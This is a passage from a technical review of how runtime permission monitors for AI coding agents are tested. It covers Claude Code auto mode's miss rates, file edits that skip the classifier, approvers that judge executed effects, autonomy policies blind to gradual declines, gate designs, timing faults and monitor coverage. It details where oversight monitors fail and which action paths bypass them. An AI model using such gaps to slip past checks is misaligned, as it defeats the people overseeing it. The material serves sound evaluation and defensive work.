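Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier. In one, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as approval for a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. In others, it treated approval of one earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In about five of the roughly nine misses on the 52 real cases, the first stage caught the action and the second released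 it. This fits the explanation, since only the second stage can reason its way to a justification for allowing an action.

Anthropic tuned the first stage on the 52 cases and used them to choose what the classifier should read, so they are not a held-out set, meaning cases that the developers have not seen and cannot tune against. For the false-alarm rate, Anthropic does not explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless, or whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and edits that never reach the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among calls that the classifier judged is higher than 0.4%.

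Anthropic described the 17% as substantially better than running with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. When Anthropic later made auto mode the default, it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested.

### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used their own benchmark, AmPermBench, to test auto mode as it stood in April 2026. Its 128 prompts cover four routine chores: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The user's general aim is clear, but the prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many objects it might cover, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, one prompt names the exact job to cancel, while a vaguer one reads "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

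An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the prompts in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. An action counts as safe only if everything it affects matches the ticket, owner and environment in the request. If the user asks to cancel the job on ticket 4812, cancelling job-dev-4812-a is safe, but cancelling its neighbour job-dev-4812-s is not.

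Claude Opus labelled each action by this rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels changes the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But those six come from a sample, and at the same rate about 30 of the 253 labels would be disputed. Even if all 30 were safe actions that Claude Opus had wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%.

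Scored against the published labels, auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. It blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but its decisions did not become more accurate. From low-impact targets to high-impact ones such as production jobs, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-alarm rate rose more, from 9.2% to 34.8%. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

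Part of the miss rate comes from actions the classifier never examines. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. AmPermBench stores the state of each imitation system in such files, for example a list of jobs in jobs.json. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file directly. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and auto mode allowed all of them. Of those 51, 49 were in the chore of deleting stored files, where auto mode missed 78 unsafe actions, or 92.9% of the total.

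Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the monitor; it used whichever tool was available. Anthropic exempts these edits because they can be reviewed later through version control, but later review does not help much if an edit takes effect at once. How much the gap matters depends on how often project files control live systems. They do in infrastructure-as-code, where engineers describe servers and services in text files that software then applies, but an ordinary source file does nothing until someone runs it.

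### How one product gets 17% and 81%

The two tests differ in the workload, the labelling rule and the denominator.

| Dangerous actions counted | Number | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's real overeager actions | 52 | about 9 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier saw | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| AmPermBench, file edits it did not see | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| AmPermBench, all | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

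Anthropic's workload consists of things that went wrong in ordinary sessions, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote prompts that make mistakes easy by placing forbidden objects next to permitted ones with similar names. Many of the resulting errors look routine. A command to delete one wrong branch looks just like one to delete the right branch, though an attempt to delete a whole batch looks suspicious.

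The labelling rule widens the difference. Anthropic's set labels an action dangerous because a person objected to it, whereas AmPermBench does so if the action touches a single object outside the permitted set, even if nobody would mind. To apply AmPermBench's rule, a monitor needs information about who owns which job. The classifier in Anthropic's original design often lacked this information because it did not receive tool results. Together, workload and labelling raise the miss rate from 17% to 70.3% on actions that the classifier judged. The published results don't show how much each contributes, because neither set has labels made under the other's rule.

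The step from 70.3% to 81.0% is just a change of denominator. Adding the 51 unsafe file edits to both counts turns 64 out of 91 into 115 out of 142. The same step can make a much larger difference to a better classifier. If 36% of dangerous actions were unchecked file edits, as in AmPermBench, and the classifier missed 17% of the rest, the end-to-end miss rate would be:

0.36 × 100% + 0.64 × 17% ≈ 47%

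Denominators are also easy to mix up. For restarting services, Ji and colleagues give a false-alarm rate of 29.5%, which is 13 wrongly blocked actions out of all 44. Elsewhere they define the rate as a share of safe actions only, which here would be 13 out of 40, or 32.5%.

The 17% and 81% miss rates for auto mode therefore each apply only to the kind of actions tested. The 17% covers dangers that Anthropic's employees noticed and that reached the classifier. It is based on only 52 cases, so it is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. The 81% covers deliberately ambiguous operations work in which files hold the system's state. A company that wants to know its own miss rate has to test on its own mix of work and decide for itself what counts as dangerous.

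### Several approval systems on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by running several systems on the same tasks with the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash. They argue that the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. For example, "make clean" runs whatever commands the project's Makefile defines for it, so an approver that reads only "make clean" can't tell whether it will delete temporary files or the source code.

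Their own system, Caper, runs each command first and judges it afterwards. It saves a snapshot of the container, cuts off the network, runs the command and records what it does. A language model then reads a short report of the effects, such as files changed, passwords read and connections attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

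The comparison uses 682 tasks from SABER and 102 hidden-harm tasks, each with a safe twin. The first two columns of results show the share of tasks that ended in harm. The last two show how often each system blocked the command that causes the harm and how often it blocked the same command in the safe twin.

| System | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden-harm tasks | Harmful command blocked | Same command blocked in safe twin |
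|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE (rules and a model judge) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard (guard model) | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (guard model) | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% | 0% |
| YoloFS (agent reviews its own changes) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
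| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Without any approval system, the agent caused harm in only 19.7% of the SABER tasks. Most of the safe outcomes would therefore have happened without a monitor, so the harm figures don't measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action. The last two columns are closer to a test of the monitor itself. All five systems that judge from text blocked harmful and harmless versions of a command almost equally often.

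Making such an approver stricter doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues withheld the report of effects from Caper's own approver, harm on the hidden-harm tasks was only 17.6%, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Adding the same model's prediction of the effects, made before the command ran, reduced harm to 3.9% but left false alarms at 61.8%. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and false alarms fell to 1.0%.

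YoloFS shows the agent what changed after each command and leaves it to undo any damage. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks, and 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS did slightly worse than running without approval. One reason is that an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

Some of Caper's advantage comes from the choice of test. Wu and colleagues built the hidden-harm benchmark around damage that only execution reveals, which is what Caper observes. Caper's lead is smaller on SABER, which is a more neutral test. Caper also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%, because the agent gave up or asked for help more often. The tasks don't include an attacker who knows about Caper and writes a tool that behaves well in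 a sandbox.

Wu and colleagues tested a much later version of auto mode than the one in AmPermBench. They ran the official Claude Code program, version 2.1.288, with its own rules and instructions, but used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, as the classifier in place of Anthropic's own model. The results are therefore better evidence about auto mode's design than about how well Anthropic's model judges actions. In that version, ordinary file edits inside the working directory still skipped the classifier.

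### Whether the monitor beats chance

A monitor that blocks 20% of all actions at random will on average stop 20% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, giving it a miss rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Whatever share it blocks at random, the two rates add up to 100% on average. A monitor distinguishes dangerous from harmless actions only if its two rates add up to less than 100%.

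Gurram applied this kind of test to a monitor that makes an agent abstain from answering. It follows fixed rules: the agent must abstain after a second failed tool call, or if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. An agent using GPT-4o-mini worked through 475 checkable tasks with the monitor and again without it. Without the monitor, it got 331 wrong, or about 70%. With the monitor, it abstained on 186 tasks. If the monitor had picked those tasks at random, the unmonitored agent should have got about 130 of them wrong:

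186 × 331 / 475 ≈ 130

It had got only 100 of them wrong, so the monitor did worse than random selection, partly because its rule about numbers also reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. The number of correct answers fell from 144 to 41.

This result does not quite prove that the monitor was worse than chance, because the two sets of answers come from separate runs, and identical runs of this agent can differ on about 15% of labels. Gurram concludes only that the result doesn't support the claim that the monitor selects wrong answers.

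The same monitor had looked useful under poorer labels. When Gurram marked answers by whether they shared words with a reference text, the monitor reduced wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of 600 tasks. Random abstention at the same rate would have reduced them to 37.1%, so even with these labels only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing which tasks to abstain on, and the rest came from answering fewer questions.

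Other monitors pass such a test. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) presents one that uses the first part of a coding agent's run to predict whether the run will fail. It was better at ranking failing runs above successful ones than a baseline that flags every run.

By Anthropic's own figures, auto mode did far better than chance, blocking 83% of the real overeager actions and 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. But on AmPermBench it did about as well as random blocking. The share of unsafe actions it missed and the share of safe actions it blocked add up to 100.8%, and random blocking would give about 100%. Auto mode blocked 49 of the 253 actions, including 27 unsafe ones, while blocking 49 at random would have stopped 27 or 28 unsafe ones. The result is similar without the file edits. Among the 160 actions that the classifier saw, it blocked 29.7% of the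 unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones.

However, the total combines chores with different results. In job cancellation, 15 of auto mode's 21 blocks stopped an unsafe action, about twice the seven or eight expected by chance. In the other three chores combined, 12 of 28 blocks did, against about 13 expected by chance.

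## Simulated runs, injected failures and rare states

A test on labelled actions assumes that each action has one right answer. When a rule moves an agent between autonomy levels, the right answer also depends on what happened earlier in the run. Shihab and colleagues built histories that brought agents under TRAP to the same condition: trust 0.68, stability 0.76 and risk 0.16, which gives a readiness of 0.536. One agent reached it at level 0 and another at level 3. Both levels follow from the rule, so a tester who looks only at the present condition can't tell whether the monitor worked.

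The gap doesn't always close. If readiness stays at 0.536, the first agent climbs to level 2 and stops, because promotion to level 3 requires at least 0.55, while the second agent keeps level 3. Such differences also arise in ordinary simulated runs, where roughly half of the conditions that recurred occurred at two or more levels.

Testers therefore have to run whole sequences. They can simulate the signals that a monitor reads, or they can inject a failure, which means deliberately causing a fault at a known moment so that they can measure how long the monitor takes to respond.

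### Five policies on the same 100 runs

TRAP demotes an agent at once when its readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, but promotes it only after three good intervals in a row. Shihab and colleagues tested this rule on 100 simulated runs of 100 intervals each. A program generated the three signals, so no agent took part. In each run, conditions are stable until interval 40, when trust drops by 0.20 to 0.40, stability drops by 0.10 to 0.25, and risk jumps from at most 0.30 to at least 0.60. Recovery begins at interval 60.

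Four simpler policies were tested on the same 100 runs, so different inputs can't explain differences in the results. The static policy keeps its starting level throughout. The trust-only and risk-only policies apply TRAP's rule to a single signal. The symmetric policy uses the full readiness score but needs three consecutive observations to demote an agent as well as to promote one.

The restriction delay is the number of intervals from the start of the breakdown to the first demotion, and the recovery delay is the number from the start of recovery to the first promotion. Excess authority is the number of intervals, out of the 20 in the breakdown, in which the agent's level is higher than the one its readiness maps to.

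| Policy | Restriction delay | Recovery delay | Share of promotions granted during the breakdown | Excess authority (of 20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | – | – | – | 19.85 |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.13 | 1.0% | 17.24 |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.28 | 24.1% | 4.41 |
| Symmetric | 2.00 | 17.14 | 0% | 9.79 |
| TRAP | 0 | 10.72 | 0% | 0.81 |

The symmetric policy made its first demotion only two intervals later than TRAP, but it left agents with too much authority for about half of the breakdown. It demotes agents one level at a time, and only when readiness is at least 0.05 below the current level's lower edge, so it can leave them a level too high. A short delay before the first demotion therefore doesn't mean that the agent soon reaches the right level.

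The risk-only policy recovered fastest, but it granted almost a quarter of its promotions during the breakdown. The excess authority of the two single-signal policies is hard to compare with that of the other policies, because they granted too high a level even before anything went wrong. Trust alone and the absence of risk each usually give a higher number than the combined score.

TRAP's recovery looks quicker partly because of how the researchers measured it. On 65 of the 99 runs that allow a comparison, TRAP and the symmetric policy made their first promotion in the same interval. On the other 34, TRAP made its first promotion about 19 intervals earlier on average, probably because the symmetric policy had stopped a level too high, and an agent at a higher level needs more readiness to earn its next promotion. The 0.05 margin is a third of a level's width, which roughly matches the share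 of runs affected. Measuring the time until the agent regains its former level would be fairer.

### When the decline is gradual

Shihab and colleagues measured how much it matters that TRAP ignores slow declines. They reused every random draw from the 100 runs but spread the same breakdown over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table gives the average excess authority, out of 20 intervals.

| Policy | Abrupt | Over 5 | Over 10 | Over 20 |
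|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Static | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |

TRAP went from the best of the three to about as bad as a static policy, which never changes the level. With the breakdown spread over 5 intervals, it demoted the agent on only 4 of the 100 runs, and those 4 all still contained one step larger than 0.10. With 10 or 20 intervals, it never demoted the agent. At 20, it did slightly worse than the static policy because it had promoted the agent on 5 runs before the breakdown began.

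The figures for TRAP's gradual runs fall from left to right because a slower decline takes longer to bring readiness below the level the agent holds, so fewer of the 20 intervals count. This doesn't mean slower declines are safer. The researchers had predicted the opposite trend in writing before running the experiment.

TRAP and the symmetric policy differ, for example, when an agent at level 4 has a readiness of 0.70 that falls by 0.09 in each interval, just short of TRAP's threshold.

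| Interval | Readiness | Level it maps to | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric policy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

If readiness then stays at 0.16, the agent stays at level 4 indefinitely under TRAP. Under the symmetric policy, it reaches level 1 at interval 10 and remains there, one level too high.

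The original experiment could not have exposed this flaw. It tested TRAP's sensitivity to its settings with sharp-drop thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the restriction delay was zero for all three because the simulated breakdown lowers readiness by about 0.31 on average in a single interval. Lowering the threshold wouldn't remove the flaw, because even at 0.05 a decline of 0.04 per interval would go unnoticed. Shihab and colleagues suggest keeping the fast response and adding a slower check on the readiness score, but they haven't tested that. They also haven't tested declines that come in stages, oscillate or repeat.

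A poor choice of measure can also hide the problem. The researchers define stability as the share of intervals in which the level doesn't change. TRAP's stability was 97.0% under the abrupt breakdown and between 99.7% and 99.8% under the gradual ones, which looks like an improvement if stability is the only measure considered.

### Hard gates and weighted scores

In TRAP's score, a good value can make up for a bad one. An agent with perfect trust and stability but the maximum risk has a readiness of 0.60, which maps to level 3. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) argues that no such trade-off should decide whether an agent may act. It proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a policy built on hard gates, which are mandatory checks, for instance that the information behind an action is fresh. Any failed or unknown gate blocks the action, regardless of the other results.

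To compare this rule with a weighted score, Zabolotnii wrote 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to change a file. Half are harmless, and the other 87 contain an injected fault. Of those, 63 should be blocked, for example because they write outside the permitted directory or hide a password in encoded text. The other 24 should go to a person because they move or disable tests. Three detectors look for boundary violations, secrets and changes to tests, and each reports 0 or 1. The score gives the detectors weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks a change when the total reaches 0.6. These settings come from a software vendor's worked example. Another baseline checks only the stated path and the form of the change.

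Zabolotnii later added a blind set, written by a model that had not seen the gates' code.

| Outcome | Hard gates | Score, published settings | Score, best settings | Permissions only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Should be blocked, let through (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Should go to a person, let through (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Harmless, refused (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Blind set: faulty, let through (of 79) | 35 | 78 | 35 | – |

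With the published settings, no single detector can reach 0.6. The score stopped only seven faulty changes, and in each case two detectors fired and contributed 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

With its best settings, however, the score made the same decision as the gates in every case. Zabolotnii proves when this happens. Suppose that each detector reports 0 or 1, all weights are positive, and each detector fires alone in at least one case. The two rules then agree on every case exactly when:

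0 < threshold ≤ smallest weight

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one detector is enough to cause a refusal, as with the gates. If the threshold is higher than a detector's weight, a case in which only that detector fires passes the score but fails the gate. With the weights above, the threshold must be 0.25 or lower to match the gates, and the score then no longer trades one danger against another.

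Zabolotnii first tried only the published settings, and the score looked worse than the gates in general. Trying 114 combinations of weights and thresholds overturned that conclusion, since 30 of them matched the gates exactly. The proof doesn't extend to detectors that report probabilities. For example, a detector with weight 0.25 that is 90% sure of a secret adds only 0.225 to the score, which is below a threshold of 0.25, so the secret gets through.

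The gates' zeros are weaker evidence than they look. On the first run, the gates let through 7 of the 24 cases meant for a person, and Zabolotnii then changed the test detector to catch them. For the blind set, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote 124 new cases from the policy and a public description of the gates. The gates and the tuned score let through the same 35 of the 79 faulty changes.

Zabolotnii reviewed all 35 changes that got through. Two did so only because the test program failed to create a file link that the case needed. Eleven contained obviously fake credentials, which the secret detector ignores by design. Six weakened a check inside a test, and the experiment didn't include the part of the monitor that handles such changes. The remaining 16, or 26% of the 62 changes the detectors were supposed to catch, were real gaps, such as passwords inside connection addresses and settings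 that stop whole groups of tests from running. No detector recognised these, and a decision rule can only combine what its detectors report.

The test program also produced a false success. It passed file links to the permissions-only baseline in a form that a real tool call wouldn't use, and the baseline refused them for that reason. After the correction, the baseline let all 12 through. Testers who inject a fault need to confirm that the fault took place as intended and that the monitor reacted to it, not to a side effect of the test.

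### Boundary values and timing faults

Rules often fail at their limits, so testers try values just below, at and just above each limit. TRAP demotes an agent if readiness falls by *more than* 0.10. Falls from 0.80 to 0.70 and from 0.70 to 0.60 are both exactly 0.10, so neither should trigger a demotion. But a computer that stores these numbers in the usual binary format calculates the first fall as slightly more than 0.10 and the second as slightly less, so only the first triggers a demotion.

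Time limits need the same care, because a monitor may measure time in events. In Ferrando's incident-response example, an approval stays valid for six steps, and only events that reach the monitor count as steps. If eight events have occurred since an approval but the system filtered out three diagnostic ones, the monitor counts five steps and accepts the approval.

Messages can also arrive late or not at all. Testers inject such faults where the agent connects to its tools, its language model or its safety checks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), for example, describes interceptors that delay a tool's response by about 15 seconds without changing the agent. MCP-Injector, from *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), can corrupt or delay a response. It follows a seeded random schedule, so testers can repeat the same faults. It also has a setting that changes nothing,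 which helps testers check whether the injector itself disturbs the agent.

Four timing faults matter most for a monitor that should be fail-closed.

| Injected fault | Expected response | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict arrives after the deadline | The action stays blocked | The late verdict did not release it |
| The connection drops after the action takes effect | The system checks the real state before any retry | The effect happened only once |
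| The rules or the plan change after approval | The monitor asks for a new approval | The old approval did not release the changed action |
| The monitor crashes and restarts | Actions wait until it has recovered its history | Its counters and approvals match the log |

A late verdict can be wrong even if it was right when the monitor made it. In Ferrando's system, a verdict that misses its deadline cannot change a decision already made. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) includes a condition in which a verifier's certificates become available two rounds late. The paper's random faults have fixed keys, so one system's extra calls don't change which faults the next system receives.

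*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) uses a fault in which an action takes effect but the connection is lost before the response arrives. To the agent, this looks like a failed action, so it may send a payment twice. A monitor that judges each request separately could approve both payments. The benchmark takes its results from the system's stored state rather than the agent's final message, because the agent may not know what happened.

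To test the handling of stale approvals, Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of checks, changes, approvals and proposed actions. The full contract ties each approval to the versions of the rules, information and action that the reviewer saw. It gave the intended result in all 18 sequences. A version that applied the same gates without remembering earlier events got 12 right, one that kept approvals after the rules or context changed got 13, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected results, so the full contract's perfect score only shows that the program matches its author's intentions. The other results show which errors each simplification causes.

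The effect of a crash depends on which events the monitor loses. In one of Ferrando's tests, the monitor received no record of approvals and blocked both of the legitimate reports. That error is much less harmful than letting a forbidden action through, which would happen if the monitor lost the record of a withdrawn approval. Ferrando's system therefore marks a monitor as out of sync when events go missing, so that it doesn't continue from an outdated state.

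Testers also need to combine faults. Suppose a verdict can be on time, late or missing; an approval can be absent, current or stale; a connection can hold, fail before the action or fail after it; and the monitor may or may not have restarted. Testing each fault alone, plus one normal run, takes eight runs. Testing every combination takes 54, but nine well-chosen runs can include every pair of conditions.

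Testing faults in pairs may not be enough. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, simulated aircraft encounters and found that near collisions rarely had a single cause and more often required several manoeuvres and delays to coincide. Timing adds further cases. If three faults can each occur at any of 20 steps, that one combination has 8,000 versions. A model checker can go through every state of a small rule, but testers can't try every sequence with a live agent.

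### Importance sampling

Random testing is a poor way to measure very rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 10 million runs.

Importance sampling reduces that number by making dangerous conditions common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of a situation x in normal use and Q(x) its probability in the test. The failure indicator f(x) is 1 if the monitor fails in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After N test runs, the estimated failure rate in normal use is:

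estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Each run has weight P/Q, where P is its probability in normal use and Q is its probability in the test. A run that is 500 times as likely in the test as in normal use therefore counts as 1/500 of a run.

Suppose a connection drops in 1 of 1,000 normal runs, and the monitor fails in 20% of the runs with a drop and in no others. Its true failure rate is 0.0002. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester would most likely see no failure at all. If the test instead drops the connection in half of its 1,000 runs, the tester can expect about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is:

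100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002

The standard error is about 0.00002, a tenth of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need more than half a million runs for the same precision.

The estimate is only as accurate as P. If connections drop ten times as often as the tester believes, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and further test runs won't reveal the error.

The test must also cover every way of failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that weights become extremely large when the test rarely produces a failure that matters in normal use. Suppose the monitor also fails whenever an approval expires during a check, which happens in 5 of 10,000 normal runs but only 1 of 100,000 test runs. The estimated failure rate would be correct on average over many test campaigns, but nearly every single campaign would give a misleading result. About 99 of 100 would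 miss this failure and give an estimate of 0.0002, when the true rate is about 0.0007. The remaining one would include the failure once, with a weight of 50, and give an estimate of about 0.05.

Kim and colleagues limit this problem by drawing some of the test runs from the normal mix. If a tenth of the runs come from that mix, no weight can exceed 10. They start with ordinary sampling, then repeatedly shift the test towards the conditions that produced failures to find which ones are worth testing more often. They tried this on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be swapped. For one model and one type of problem, about 82% of the failures occurred with a single value, the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling.

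Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When it made 10,000 random attempts at each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. To measure such rare answers with fewer attempts, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model so that it misbehaved more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted the results to correct for the change. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

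Neither experiment involved a runtime monitor. Long agent runs add a difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each of 20 steps is twice as likely in the test as in normal use, the weight is about one in a million. Angell and colleagues had a similar problem with long answers. One of their remedies was to have the altered model write only the beginning and the original model write the rest. A tester could likewise force a fault early in a run and then let the agent continue without intervening again.

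### Adaptive stress testing

Importance sampling estimates how often a system fails, but to fix it, engineers also need to know which sequence of events leads to the failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one, because almost any system will fail if enough goes wrong at once, and a list of all conceivable failures would be endless and mostly irrelevant.

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a game. A learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulator, such as another pilot's manoeuvres, and receives a reward:

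- for each step, the logarithm of that step's probability;
- at the end, a bonus if the system failed;
- if it didn't fail, a penalty equal to how far it was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so more likely sequences score higher. A failure that needs one event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2 before the bonus. One that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9 because it is ten times as likely. The penalty shows when the search is getting closer to a failure, even if no run has failed yet.

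The search doesn't require access to the system's internals. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) also describes the aircraft application, in which the search controls only the simulator's random seeds. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. The encounters began in positions likely to end in a near collision, and the search then steered them towards one, so these figures aren't accident rates. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no near collisions.

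Some of these failures resemble the timing faults of agent monitors. In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a simulated pilot to climb, and the pilot responded after the usual five seconds. During the delay the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the climb began from below the other aircraft and brought them closer together. A monitor's command to undo an agent's file changes could do similar harm if the files change again before the command takes effect. In another encounter, three aircraft exchanged messages in pairs to coordinate which would climb. Each received conflicting messages, and all three got the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation.

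The method can also compare two systems by searching for disturbances under which only one of them fails. Searching from 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 sequences in which ACAS X had a near collision and its predecessor TCAS did not, and 39 in which only TCAS did. If a search finds no failure, the system may be safe in that situation or the search may have missed one.

Engineers could base the probabilities for aircraft on a large body of radar data. Testers of agent monitors have no comparable record of how often approvals go stale or connections drop. They can still run the search with guessed probabilities, but its ranking of failures by likelihood would also be a guess.

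### From a simulated run to a real one

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a weakest-link rule for evidence from artificial environments, under which a claim about real use is no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot passes many simulated tests and then presses too hard on a real object, partly because the simulator's clock was perfectly regular. More runs on the same simulator would not have revealed the problem.

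By this standard, the TRAP experiments can't show that the policy would keep a real agent safe. That claim needs evidence that the trust, stability and risk estimates follow an agent's actual behaviour and that each level carries suitable permissions, and the simulation provides neither. The negative result on gradual declines carries over to real agents more easily, because it follows from the policy's rule rather than the simulated signals.

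The contract experiments have a similar gap. They show how gates, scores and remembered approvals behave on constructed faults, but not how often such faults occur or what is lost when actions are refused. In a final test on 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract matched the labels of two language-model judges every time. A conventional system that also tracked versions, approvals and reviewers did the same, so the contract showed no advantage.

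Zabolotnii describes the study needed next. Two qualified reviewers would label records of consequential real tasks before anyone adds a fault. The testers would then inject one planned fault into one copy of each record and compare the contract with a system that has the same detectors and an equally good memory. They would count the harmful actions released, the harmless ones refused and the reviews completed, and measure the delay to the service.

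## Measuring which actions the monitor sees

Most of the tests so far examine how a monitor handles the actions it receives, so actions that bypass the monitor usually don't appear in the results. AmPermBench was an exception because it also counted the file edits that auto mode allows without sending them to its classifier.

### Three meanings of coverage

Testers call the share of actions that pass through a monitor its coverage. They also use "coverage" for how many of the monitor's states and transitions a test suite exercises, and for how many branches of the monitor's code the suite runs. A high figure for one of these is weak evidence of a high figure for the others.

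Suppose the gate in the three-level monitor from the section on proofs has three branches: block if there is no approval, block if the approval is stale, and otherwise let the action run. A tester writes three tests. Each promotes the agent to level 1 and then requests a destructive action, the first without an approval, the second straight after an approval, and the third after the approval has expired. In real use last week, the agent deleted two files with the delete tool, which the gate controls, and 198 with a clean-up script that the gate doesn't inspect.

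| What the tester counts | Total | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Branches of the gate's code that the tests ran | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Combinations of state and event that the tests exercised | 35 | 6 | 17% |
| Deletions that crossed the gate | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The 35 combinations are the seven reachable states times the five events. No test enters level 2 or demotes an agent that holds a current approval, so the tests would miss a fault that kept the approval valid after a demotion. The figures can also differ in the other direction, since a gate on the only route to the files sees every deletion even if nobody has tested the gate.

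### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In security engineering, complete mediation means that every action has to pass a check. *Metis* (2026) notes that this design principle is older than language-model agents. It is the first of Ferrando's four conditions for a gate that prevents every violation.

To measure how far real controls fall short of it, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They then worked out which of these paths a control can check from each of eight placements. One placement is no control at all, as a baseline. The others are in three parts of the system:

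- At a gateway between the agent and its tool servers. The simplest gateway handles only tool calls over HTTP. A second version also blocks direct network connections, and a third also routes local tool servers through the gateway.
- Inside the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop and passes on its tool calls. The control can be the harness's own permission system, that system plus a gateway, or a policy engine that rules on each tool call.
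- In the kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files, starts processes and makes network connections on behalf of every program.

An action is *checked* if it crosses the control and *bypassed* if it takes effect without crossing it. It is *prevented* if something other than the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it. The table gives the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived from the designs. The three placements inside the harness have the same outcomes. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how engineers connect the parts.

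| Path | Simplest gateway | Strictest gateway | Inside the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
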